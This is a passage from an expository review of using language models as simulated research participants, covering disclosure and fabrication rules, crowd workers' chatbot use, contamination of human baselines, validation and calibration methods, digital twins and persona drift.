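Some people may not want to be protected from research by being replaced with a model. Agnew and colleagues argue that replacing people denies them a part in weighing the risks of research against their rights. A survivor of abuse, for example, may decide that an upsetting interview is worth it. This objection applies however accurate the model is, but it doesn't apply to every dangerous subject. Nadia, one of the interviewed researchers, suggested simulating members of hate groups to develop defenses against them online. The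 simulation would protect the researcher, and few people would argue that members of a hate group are owed a share of power in the project.

### Simulations that bring people in

The objections about inclusion are weakest when a model helps researchers prepare to study real people. *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents Rehearsim, a tool for this purpose. A researcher describes a study, and the tool proposes five to eight subgroups that might be worth interviewing. It builds simulated participants from published research on the chosen subgroups, and the researcher can trace each participant's characteristics back to the papers. The simulated participants then answer the draft interview questions.

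Twenty-one qualitative researchers tried this kind of rehearsal. It led some to reconsider whom they should recruit, and it helped them find gaps in their questions and write follow-ups. For the transit agency, the most useful result might be discovering that its list of interviewees included no one who uses a wheelchair. The agency would then have to recruit a rider who does.

The researchers also identified risks. The simulated participants were so cooperative that a weak question could seem to work. When one mentioned something unexpected, a researcher might dismiss it as a model error instead of following it up. Themes the tool found in the simulated answers could influence how a researcher later interpreted real ones. The researchers believed their interview plans had improved, but this belief only partly matched the changes they had made. The study did not observe them interviewing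 real people, so it does not show whether those interviews went better.

Models can also help people take part rather than replace them. In *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), participants in a trial consultation on an urban project could ask two AI agents, Flo and Gustavo, about the project. This step was optional, but on average participants exchanged about five turns with Flo and eight with Gustavo. Their questions revealed what the municipality's material had not explained.

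Agnew and colleagues suggest a way to make even substitution more acceptable. People would help set a project's agenda and then supervise their simulated substitutes, and they could object and seek redress if the substitutes misrepresented them. This would address part of the inclusion objection by giving people back some control over what is said in their name, but it would also use up some of the time and money that replacement was supposed to save.

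## How do simulated answers affect honesty and trust in research?

Suppose a transit agency publishes 60 sets of chart ratings written by a language model. If the agency discloses this, readers can decide how much to trust the ratings. If it claims that riders gave the ratings, it has fabricated its data. An agency could also make that claim by honest mistake, if it paid 60 people to rate the charts and some of them had a chatbot answer. The numbers could look the same in every case, so readers depend on what researchers disclose and on what participants tell the researchers.

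### Disclosed and undisclosed simulation

*Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), which uses personas to test real-world decisions, discloses in one sentence that all the user responses it reports are synthetic. Readers therefore know what kind of data they are looking at, but they cannot check it because the case-level records are confidential.

Passing off simulated answers as human is fabrication under ordinary research rules. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which publishes research on language technology, includes in its definition both "creating nonexistent data points" and using software to generate favorable data. The second could apply even to a study that openly uses a model. Cummins found that results can depend heavily on the model and settings, so a researcher could run many versions and report only the one that gave the desired result.

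Mandryk (2023), in *ACM Publications Policy*, advised HCI conferences that authors are responsible for anything an AI tool fabricates or falsifies in their papers. If a reasonable person would have recognized a violation as wrong, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes CHI papers, imposes a one-year publication ban and sends a letter to each author's dean, chair or supervisor.

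Few cases of fabrication come to light. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* lists 82 new complaints in fiscal 2025, three of them about falsification or research misconduct. These are complaints rather than proven cases, and the total does not show whether any involved AI. A low count is also weak evidence that fabrication is rare, because people can only report what they notice.

### How often paid participants use a model

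Hämäläinen and colleagues warned in 2023 that convincing generated answers would make crowdsourced data less trustworthy. The best evidence so far suggests the problem is real but small on at least one major platform. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of their completed studies. All 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1% of their 712,930 submissions, with no detectable increase between December 2022 and February 2026.

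About 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but 21 of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Without those 21, the rate would have been 0.4%. The overall estimate could be too low, because the researchers did not see workers' use of other chatbots, or too high, because they studied only regular ChatGPT users.

Asking participants about AI use gives very different results. In a separate survey of Prolific workers, 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI to help with a study. Others received a list of statements and reported only how many were true, so nobody had to admit to a particular one, and this method gave an estimate of 14%. About 63% of the sample used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those weekly users had used it for a study, the figure for the whole sample would be at least 43%. Some people may have forgotten a single use or not counted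 it as help, but self-reports look like a poor measure of AI use.

Suspected AI use can differ greatly between survey platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two platforms in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, but could not confirm who had used a model. The Prolific figure represents only four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%, but sampling error cannot explain the difference between the platforms. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together.

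Discouraging AI use does not always improve the data. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they suspected fewer participants of using AI (at least 27.5%), but 29.4% gave irrelevant or nearly empty answers. On Prolific, they asked 50 participants not to use AI and suspected none of them of using it. The number of suspected users fell from four to zero, which could be chance with so few people.

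Researchers cannot reliably identify answers produced with AI. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025), which draws on two Prolific surveys, notes that automatic detectors only estimate the probability that an answer was generated. A mistake either leaves a generated answer in the data or penalizes an honest participant. More than half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included ratings, choices or exact answers, which leave little or no writing to examine. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 reviewed submissions to studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI.

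Some researchers keep answers they suspect a language model wrote. In a survey reported in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing said they had seen model-generated ones. Over half of the 44 had excluded such answers, but six had kept them without special treatment. Nine of the 155 researchers who completed the survey admitted using AI to fill in parts of it.

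### Comparing a model with itself

Contamination matters twice over for simulated studies, because researchers judge a model by comparing it with human answers. Suppose a model wrote a share *c* of the supposedly human answers. If real people average *h* and the model averages *m*, the measured human average is (1 − *c*)*h* + *cm*. The apparent gap between people and the model is then

(1 − *c*)(*h* − *m*),

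assuming that the participants' chatbots answer like the model under test.

In the earlier invented example, riders read design A correctly 62% of the time and the model 98%, a gap of 36 points. If the model wrote 1% of the riders' answers, the gap would still be 35.6 points. If it wrote 80%, the gap would shrink to about 7 points, and the model would seem a good stand-in for riders because the agency was mostly comparing it with itself. The riders' true 16-point difference between the designs would also appear as only 4 points.

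Contamination may also make people look less like the model. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67% of suspected AI users passed a reading comprehension check, compared with 91% of the others, although all the chatbots the researchers tried passed. Perhaps these participants had a chatbot write their longer answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. Such answers would make people seem less accurate than they are and exaggerate the gap between them and a model.

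Written answers are a particular concern for research on flattening, because AI answers in the human sample make people seem more uniform and the model's flattening seem less severe. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected AI answers were more alike in meaning than the others, with an average similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.35. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson's comparison of identity groups may have had this problem on a small scale.

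The 1% contamination rate that Sehgal and colleagues observed is far too low to explain the large differences between people and models in earlier sections. But it is an average over many kinds of study, and participants may use AI more for tasks that require a lot of writing. Older human data, such as the original VLAT scores, contain no chatbot answers, but a model may have learned them in training. New data avoid that problem but could be contaminated. Supervised sessions with new participants largely avoid both problems but cost more.

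### Why researchers leave ethical concerns unaddressed

Researchers' own use of language models also affects whether readers can trust a study. Kapania, Wang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 HCI researchers who used language models and interviewed 16 for *I'm categorizing LLM as a productivity tool*, a separate project from the interviews with simulated participants. Of the 50 surveyed, 25 had used a model to write papers, 24 to design studies and 15 to generate data, which can include test material as well as simulated participants.

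Thirty of the 50 researchers had noticed ethical problems in their latest project, ten were unsure and ten had noticed none. The most common concerns were data privacy (19), authorship, including whether to disclose the model's use (16), and harmful output (14). Interviewees also worried that models invent facts, make different perspectives sound alike, and change without notice, so that nobody can repeat a study.

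Interviewees often did little about these concerns. Some considered their topic too harmless to need precautions, and one argued that a chatbot was "no more harmful than typical social media." Others felt they had no control over a company's model, or thought the company shared the responsibility. They also mentioned the lack of guidelines, limited funding, conference deadlines and pressure to publish. Some left ethical problems for future work.

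Interviewees were less likely to disclose their use of language models because many saw them as everyday tools. One compared them to a grammar checker, which people don't usually report using. Most had not told their ethics board either, some because they had not planned to use a model when they applied for approval. Some feared that disclosure would make others doubt their work.

Using a language model to simulate participants is not comparable to using a grammar checker, because the model's answers are the findings. The comparison is reasonable when a model corrects a paper's spelling, which does not change the findings. If readers would doubt a result once they knew that a model had produced the data, researchers have a reason to tell them. The interviews were mostly with academics in the United States and took place in late 2023, so habits may have changed since then.

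### What published papers leave out

CHI papers that used models as participants or users justified and tested that use more often than these interviews might suggest. Of the 11 that Pang and colleagues found, ten explained why they had used a model this way and tested it in some form, such as a user study or a comparison of outputs. The other was a critical study of the practice itself. The count doesn't show whether the tests were strong enough to support claims about people.

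Many papers in the review omitted basic details. Of the 146 papers that had prompted a model, 59 did not publish their prompts in the paper or the supplementary material. About 85% of the 153 papers used or studied OpenAI's closed GPT models, which can change without the researchers' knowledge, and few explained their choice of model. Authors often admitted that the model could make errors but did not specify which kind.

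Visualization papers may be worse at reporting prompts. Seto and colleagues looked at 23 papers from 2025 in which models performed visualization tasks or answered questions about charts, and 12 did not include their prompts. At IEEE VIS, the main visualization conference, nine of ten papers omitted them, compared with two of three at ACL and one of ten at EMNLP, both language technology conferences. Ten of the 12 papers discussed their prompts without giving the wording, and the other two gave only examples. The sample is small and not all of the papers were about simulated participants, but no one could repeat a simulated user study without its prompts.

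Pang and colleagues propose questions for researchers to ask themselves throughout a project. Anyone who simulates participants should ask how a model can adequately represent the target population when models are known to misrepresent people, and how a program trained on language can reflect real behavior. They should also ask how to test the model's answers, and whether proper testing would take more effort than the simulation saves. These questions are meant to prompt reflection, so readers can use them to judge a study only if the researchers also publish their responses.

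### What the rules require

ACM has the clearest requirement. Its earlier policy required authors to disclose all AI-generated content, including data. By June 2026, it had dropped this requirement for help with writing, according to *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), but authors must still disclose AI used in the research itself, including data creation, simulations and analysis. *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, from the computing education conference SIGCSE TS 2027, quotes a passage that specifically covers the "generation and collection of data," so the rule clearly applies to studies with simulated participants.

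CHI 2027's *Papers* instructions require authors to follow ACM's policy and have no separate rule for simulated participants. They encourage authors to share study materials where relevant, but do not specifically require them to share prompts. CHI 2026 (2025) listed breaking its policy on language models among the reasons a paper could be rejected without full review.

The requirement is less clear at IEEE VIS. Its *Paper Submission Guidelines* for 2026 tell authors to disclose AI-generated content in an article, such as text, figures, images and code. The examples don't include simulated ratings, and the rule appears under a heading about paper writing, so an author could argue that it doesn't cover them. Authors must also report ethics review and consent for studies with people, but that rule doesn't require them to state that a study had no human participants.

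Behavioral scientists have a more detailed tool, the GUIDE-LLM reporting checklist, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* (cited in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, 2026). Under its opening instructions, reproduced in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), authors state what they used a model for and report different uses separately. Kuo and colleagues want HCI researchers to go further and set standards for which kinds of user research can safely be automated. Researchers can't rely on ethics boards to enforce disclosure, because a study with invented personas may never reach them.

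### What a reader needs to know

To judge a simulated study, a reader needs at least the following:

- which answers came from people and which from a model, in the abstract and charts as well as the methods section
- the exact version of the model, the dates of the runs and settings such as temperature
- the full prompts, including the personas and any images
- the number of personas and the number of runs for each
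- how many answers the researchers discarded, and why
- which other models, prompts and settings they tried, and how they chose the ones they report
- who gave the human answers used for comparison, when they gave them, and what the researchers did about possible AI use
- whose interviews or records they used to build personas, and whether those people consented

Reporting the number of personas and runs matters because "600 responses" sounds like 600 people, even if they are repeated answers from 60 personas. A list of the other settings tried lets readers see whether the result appeared in most versions or only in the one the researchers chose.

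Researchers should also publish the model's raw answers. If a company changes or withdraws the model, even the full prompt will not reproduce the study. Privacy often prevents researchers from sharing human interview transcripts, but it is seldom a reason to withhold answers from wholly invented personas, which usually reveal nothing about a real participant.

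## When can simulated answers count as evidence about people?

If the transit agency discloses everything on that list, readers will know exactly how a model came to rate the two charts, but not whether riders would rate them the same way. Some critics think no evidence could show that they would, because a model differs too much from a person. Others think human data could show it, which raises the question of how much a team would need.

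### Objections in principle

In *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, Zhicheng Lin (2024) describes six fallacies in replacing human participants with language models. One is equating next-word prediction with human intelligence, even though a model has no body, no senses and no intention behind its words. Another is assuming that a model explains how people think because its answers match theirs. A model can give the same answers as people through a different process, just as digital and mechanical clocks show the same time by different means.

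These two objections rule out replacing people in some studies, however well the model's answers match theirs. Like the argument about trading places, they matter for an interview about an experience but not for a forecast, which only has to be accurate. They also matter when the agency wants an explanation, such as why riders misread a stacked chart. A model's mistakes may suggest a reason but cannot show what happens in a rider's mind.

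Lin also warns against assuming that a model answers like an average person. Developers build models to beat people on tests, then train them to be accurate and helpful. A related fallacy is to assume that a label such as "Black woman" implies a fixed set of behaviors. Researchers can measure the effects of both mistakes, such as the hyper-accuracy and flattening described earlier. These effects are reasons to test a model, and a better model or a fuller persona might pass.

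The fallacy of anthropomorphism means thinking of the model as someone with beliefs. Lin's example is the claim that one model can serve as only one participant, when it can play many characters. Avoiding this fallacy changes how researchers describe a model's rating, but doesn't show whether that rating predicts a person's.

The last fallacy is substitution, using a model's answers as the main evidence about people. Researchers need human data to know whether the answers apply to people, and Lin thinks this defeats the purpose of substitution. Even if a model's answers have been shown to match people's, they can stop matching because attitudes change after the model's training ends. This is the most serious of the six objections in practice, but it rules out replacing participants only if checking the model takes as many people as the study would have.

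*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, the published version of Lin's argument, distinguishes technical limits, which engineering can address, from conceptual limits, which come from the difference between statistical and biological intelligence. It accepts using models for role-play and quick hypothesis tests if researchers validate the output against human data.

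Lin also cites a mathematical result that building a system that behaves like a person in all circumstances is computationally intractable. This is a good reason to doubt the claim by Centaur's creators that their model, which was trained on the results of psychology experiments, could simulate behavior in any experiment that words can describe. But an agency that wants to predict mistakes on line charts doesn't need a model that matches people in all circumstances.

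### Thirty moral scenarios, slightly reworded

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) make a narrower, testable argument in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. A model learns from text, so it should do well on questions worded like its training text. But a question can be worded almost the same as a familiar one and mean something quite different.

Researchers took 30 moral scenarios from an earlier study, in which GPT-3.5's ratings had correlated with people's at 0.95, and changed a few words in each. In one scenario, a person "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him", and the researchers changed "shame" to "shave". Each of 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets ten times.

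| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 (mini version) | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People's average rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. Centaur did no better than Llama, even though its creators built it by training Llama on about 10 million human responses.

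These models are old, and a current one might well distinguish shaming from shaving. The reworded scenarios were also deliberately odd, and people disagreed about many of them. Still, a near-perfect correlation on the original scenarios did not predict the results on the reworded ones. These results support Schröder and colleagues' recommendation to validate a model again for every new research question. They also advise psychologists not to use models as participants at all, but 30 scenarios and four models are not enough evidence for that.

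### Why a past match is not enough

Hullman and colleagues use the term "heuristic validation" for when researchers show that a model agrees with people in one setting, then rely on the model alone in a related one. They draw on work by the economist Jens Ludwig and others to set out two conditions that would make this safe.

One condition is that the model must not have trained on the kind of material used to test it, since it could then reproduce human answers from its training data. Companies seldom reveal what their largest models trained on, so researchers need either a model with public training data or studies published after the model's training ended.

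The other condition is that the model's errors must be unrelated to whatever the study compares. High accuracy does not guarantee this. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model's labels were 90% correct, yet the effect calculated from them was off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. In the agency's case, the model's errors might favor one of the two charts. To find out, the agency would have to ask riders about both charts, which would already give it the answer it wanted from the model.

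A team can do better by choosing its test cases at random. Suppose the agency has 24 possible charts, made from three layouts, four color schemes and two ways of labeling the lines. It could pick eight at random, show them to riders and measure the model's error on each. The average error on those eight would be a fair estimate for all 24 because the choice was random, even if the model has memorized some of them. With only eight charts, the estimate would be rough, and it would not apply to a map or a table. Past studies, by contrast, are not a random sample of future ones. They may include many findings that experts would have guessed, and Shao's team found that a model did best on those.

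Hullman and colleagues see less risk in using a model to choose which ideas to test on people, but they warn that models produce many false positives. In Cui and colleagues' large replication of psychology experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

If one model had both of those rates, its significant results would not help identify which design changes work. Suppose 10 out of 100 design changes really help riders. The model would flag about 8 of those 10 and 75 of the other 90, so only about one in ten flagged changes would help, the same share as among all 100. Ranking the changes by predicted benefit could still be useful. Hullman and colleagues expect such rankings to be less precise than they look, and want laboratories to publish them alongside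 the human results so that others can learn how much less precise they are.

### Twelve classic experiments

A single successful match can also mislead readers about how often models match people. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 12 well-known experiments on topics such as first impressions, trust and the effect of an arbitrary number on later estimates. It ran ten models through the original procedures and applied the original statistical tests. Each model took part under four conditions: with no role, as an unspecified human participant, with demographic details, and with those details plus a life story.

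Their main score is the probability that the human and simulated data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. For each test it is

*S* = π_h π_a + (1 − π_h)(1 − π_a),

where π_h is the probability that the effect is real given the human data, and π_a is the same probability given the simulated data. Both start from even odds. If the simulated data leave the matter completely undecided, π_a is 0.5 and *S* is 0.5, whatever the people did.

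| | No role | "Human participant" | Demographic details | Details and life story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Mistral Small Creative | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Ten models mixed at random | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Gemini with demographic details had the best score of any model in any setup, but its 0.50 was no better than the score for data that left every question undecided. A separate score for matching effect sizes, where 1 is perfect, stayed below 0.3 in every setup.

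Demographic details improved the main score for nine of the ten models, but adding a life story helped some models and hurt others. Mixing the models produced some of the lowest scores, so researchers can't reproduce the variety among people just by combining models.

Most of the ten models were small or inexpensive, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models available. However, the experiments are famous and date from 1946 to 2003. The models' training data probably described many of them, which should have made the task easier.

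### Correcting a model with human answers

Statistical calibration doesn't require an accurate model. It uses a small human sample to measure the model's average error, then subtracts that error from a larger set of simulated answers. The agency would ask *n* riders to rate a chart and have the model answer as each of those riders. It would also have the model answer as *N* other riders, whom it never asks. The basic estimate of the average rider's rating is

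(1/*N*) Σ *f*ⱼ + (1/*n*) Σ (*Y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ),

where *f*ⱼ is the simulated answer for rider *j* in the large group, and *Y*ᵢ and *f*ᵢ are the real and simulated answers for rider *i* in the small one.

Suppose the model simulates 1,000 riders and gives design B an average ease rating of 6.5. Forty real riders give it 5.1, and the model gives it 6.6 when simulating those same 40. The average error is 5.1 − 6.6 = −1.5, so the corrected estimate is 6.5 − 1.5 = 5.0. The model's ratings are far too high, but the correction removes that error. The estimate falls from 5.1 to 5.0 only because the model's ratings indicate that these 40 riders are slightly easier to please than riders in general. To compare two designs, the agency would calculate a corrected estimate for each and subtract one from the other.

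For this method to work, the agency must draw the riders and the personas from the same population, most simply at random from one list. If the 40 people come from Prolific and the 1,000 personas describe the agency's passengers, the correction measures the model's error for the wrong people. The agency can allow for unequal chances of selection if it knows them. It must also use the same model, prompt and type of persona for both groups, and must not have used the riders' answers to train the model. Forty riders may be too few to measure the error well. Hullman and colleagues stress that the guarantee applies to large samples, and that any single estimate can still be wrong.

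### How many people the model is worth

The basic estimate can be less precise than the human average alone, because a model that predicts individuals badly adds noise. Newer versions of the method therefore give the model a weight, λ:

*Ȳ* − λ(*f̄*ₙ − *f̄*_N),

where *Ȳ* is the real riders' average, *f̄*ₙ is the model's average for those same riders and *f̄*_N is its average for the large group. A weight of 1 gives the basic estimate, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. If simulated answers are unlimited, the variance of the estimate is

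(*s*_Y² − 2λ*r* *s*_Y *s*_f + λ²*s*_f²) / *n*,

where *s*_Y and *s*_f are the standard deviations of the real and simulated answers, and *r* is the correlation between them across individuals. The variance is smallest when λ = *r* *s*_Y / *s*_f, which gives *s*_Y²(1 − *r*²) / *n*. An average from *n* people alone has a variance of *s*_Y² / *n*, so with the model's help *n* people are worth *n* / (1 − *r*²) people.

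| Correlation *r* | 100 people are worth, with the best weight | 100 people are worth, with a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 196 | 167 |
| 0.9 | 526 | 500 |

The last column assumes that the real and simulated answers are equally spread out. With a correlation of 0.3, using the model without the right weight would reduce precision as much as discarding 29 of the 100 people's answers. With the best weight, the agency's 40 riders would give an estimate about as precise as 44 riders would without the model. At the $10 Kuo's team paid each participant, the model would save the agency about $40.

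Here *r* measures how well the model predicts which riders will rate a chart higher or lower than others who saw the same chart. It differs from the 0.85 correlation that Hewitt and colleagues reported, which compared average effects across experiments. A model that gave every rider the true average would be perfectly accurate about the group but would save the agency nothing. In the study by Shao's team, GPT-4V came close to giving everyone the same answer. Running such a model more often would not help, because the formula already assumes unlimited simulated answers.

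The gains in real studies have been small. Hullman and colleagues describe one that combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined data were as precise as at most 11,275 human decisions, which by this formula implies a correlation of about 0.35. Another project added simulated answers to 100 human ones in two large surveys and gained up to 14%. Better models may increase these gains, but people often answer the same question differently on different days, and no model can predict all of that variation.

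Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a team that has collected enough human data to measure the model's error would still need the model. A 13% gain could be worth the extra work in a large, expensive health study, but probably not in a short online test of two charts.

### Whether digital twins know enough about individuals

A digital twin should have a better chance of predicting an individual, because it draws on a long record of that person's answers. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used Twin-2K, which contains more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. Twins built from these data had predicted unseen answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. The twins had also reproduced about half of the behavioral effects that their creators tested.

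Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 behavioral studies from Twin-2K to find out how many human answers such twins could save. They found that twins could reproduce average effects while revealing little about which people differed from the average. This is possible because shuffling the twins' answers among everyone who saw the same chart would preserve the averages and the spread but remove the correlation with the real individuals. Conversely, twins that rated every chart two points too high but ranked riders correctly would look inaccurate, yet they would be very useful after calibration.

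Many of the 12 studies had no obvious connection to the information about people that the twins were given. The researchers therefore added a study in which knowing a person's party should help. It examined what members of one US political party think the other party believes about them. Newer models and richer information improved some measures, but they did not reliably reduce the number of people a study needed. Small human samples often did not produce stable gains.

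The added study also shows why the sampling assumptions matter. The Twin-2K participants had never answered that study's questions, so the researchers had to measure the model's error on the original study's participants and apply the correction to the Twin-2K group. They could not confirm that the correction was right for that group.

### Less accurate than a lookup table

Most simulated participants are based on a few demographic facts, not 500 answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested how well four models could predict individuals' survey answers from such facts. It used ten questions from the General Social Survey of Americans and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries, with profiles of about 100 respondents per question. It compared the models' predictions with those from a lookup table that gives the most common answer among people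 with similar demographics.

| Correct individual answers | US attitudes | Values in 63 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 17.9% |

The comparison somewhat favors the lookup table, because it was built from thousands of other people's answers to the same questions. A team with a new question would have no such table. But the result means that accuracy at predicting individual answers can seem good without showing that a model adds anything to simple statistics.

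The models were much better at reproducing the overall distribution of answers, especially when the researchers asked for the probability of each option instead of one person's answer. Kuric and colleagues also found that models simulated first clicks better when they estimated a whole group's behavior than when they played each participant.

Good overall distributions can hide serious errors about groups. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the models' answers. Chen and colleagues present this as the opposite of flattening, though the two can occur together. The share of variation that a group label explains is

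between-group variation / (between-group variation + within-group variation),

so making the members of each group more alike raises it even if the groups move no further apart. In this case the models also moved the groups apart, exaggerating the gaps between them two- to fourfold.

These errors would affect decisions. When Chen and colleagues used the simulated answers to find the group with the most extreme view on a question, they identified the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases. If the agency used simulated answers to decide which riders most needed a simpler chart, it could redesign the chart for the wrong people. The larger models exaggerated group differences at least as much as the smallest one. The study covered attitude surveys and simple demographic profiles, so it doesn't show how well a model would do with chart questions or detailed interviews.

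### When a design changes the simulated user

If riders have rated both designs, calibration can correct errors that favor one of them. Without those ratings, a simulated comparison is subject to the drift described earlier, in which the design under test changes the person the model is playing. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin and colleagues attribute this drift to the way models learn. In ordinary text, people who read complicated charts tend to be used to them, so a model that receives a complicated chart may infer that the reader is experienced.

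A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort results. Suppose half of all riders are used to charts. They rate the ease of design A at 5.5 and design B at 6.0, while the other riders rate them at 3.5 and 4.0. The model reproduces all four ratings exactly, but design A's crowded lines lead it to simulate a rider who is used to charts in 65% of runs, compared with 35% for design B.

| | Used to charts | Average rating |
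|---|---|---|
| Riders, design A | 50% | 4.5 |
| Riders, design B | 50% | 5.0 |
| Model, design A | 65% | 4.8 |
| Model, design B | 35% | 4.7 |

Both kinds of rider find design B easier by half a point, yet the model's averages favor design A. The difference it reports is the true effect plus the effect of the change in users:

−0.1 = 0.5 − 0.6.

To check for drift, the agency can show the model a design and then ask something that the design could not have changed, such as "How often did you read charts last year?" It should ask this in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question doesn't affect the rating. Lin and colleagues measure the gap between the two sets of answers with the total variation distance,

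½ Σ |P(*z* | B) − P(*z* | A)|,

where *z* is each possible answer. It is 0 if the answers have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap at all. In the example it is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Random variation alone would keep it slightly above 0, so the agency should also compare two batches of answers to the same design.

The proposed remedy is to fill in the persona's missing details. For each simulated rider, the agency pools the answers given under both designs, picks one at random and adds it to the persona. It then runs both designs again. In the example, half of the simulated riders would now be familiar with charts under either design, and the model would correctly favor design B by half a point. If the check still shows drift, the agency adds more details and repeats the process.

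Lin and colleagues tested this with six models. In one test, simulated people read a statement for or against making border security a priority and then said how important it was to reduce illegal immigration. In two others, they talked to a software assistant that praised or criticized a book or film. Most models drifted, but the two weakest showed little drift in the film test, perhaps because they were worse at inferring what kind of person would have that conversation.

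The remedy reduced drift in many cases but made little difference for GPT-OSS-20B in the conversations. In the immigration test, adding general facts such as income and education at first increased drift in several models, while questions closely related to the topic reduced it. A longer persona is therefore not necessarily safer, and the agency would do better to specify how often its simulated riders read charts than how much they earn.

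The check can also mislead. A trait such as citizenship may stay the same while a more relevant one changes, and answers to a question close to the topic may differ because the design really affected them. The added details can also make the simulated group less like the real population. Lin and colleagues measured whether adding details reduced drift and stabilized the estimated effects, but not whether it brought those effects closer to the effects in people.
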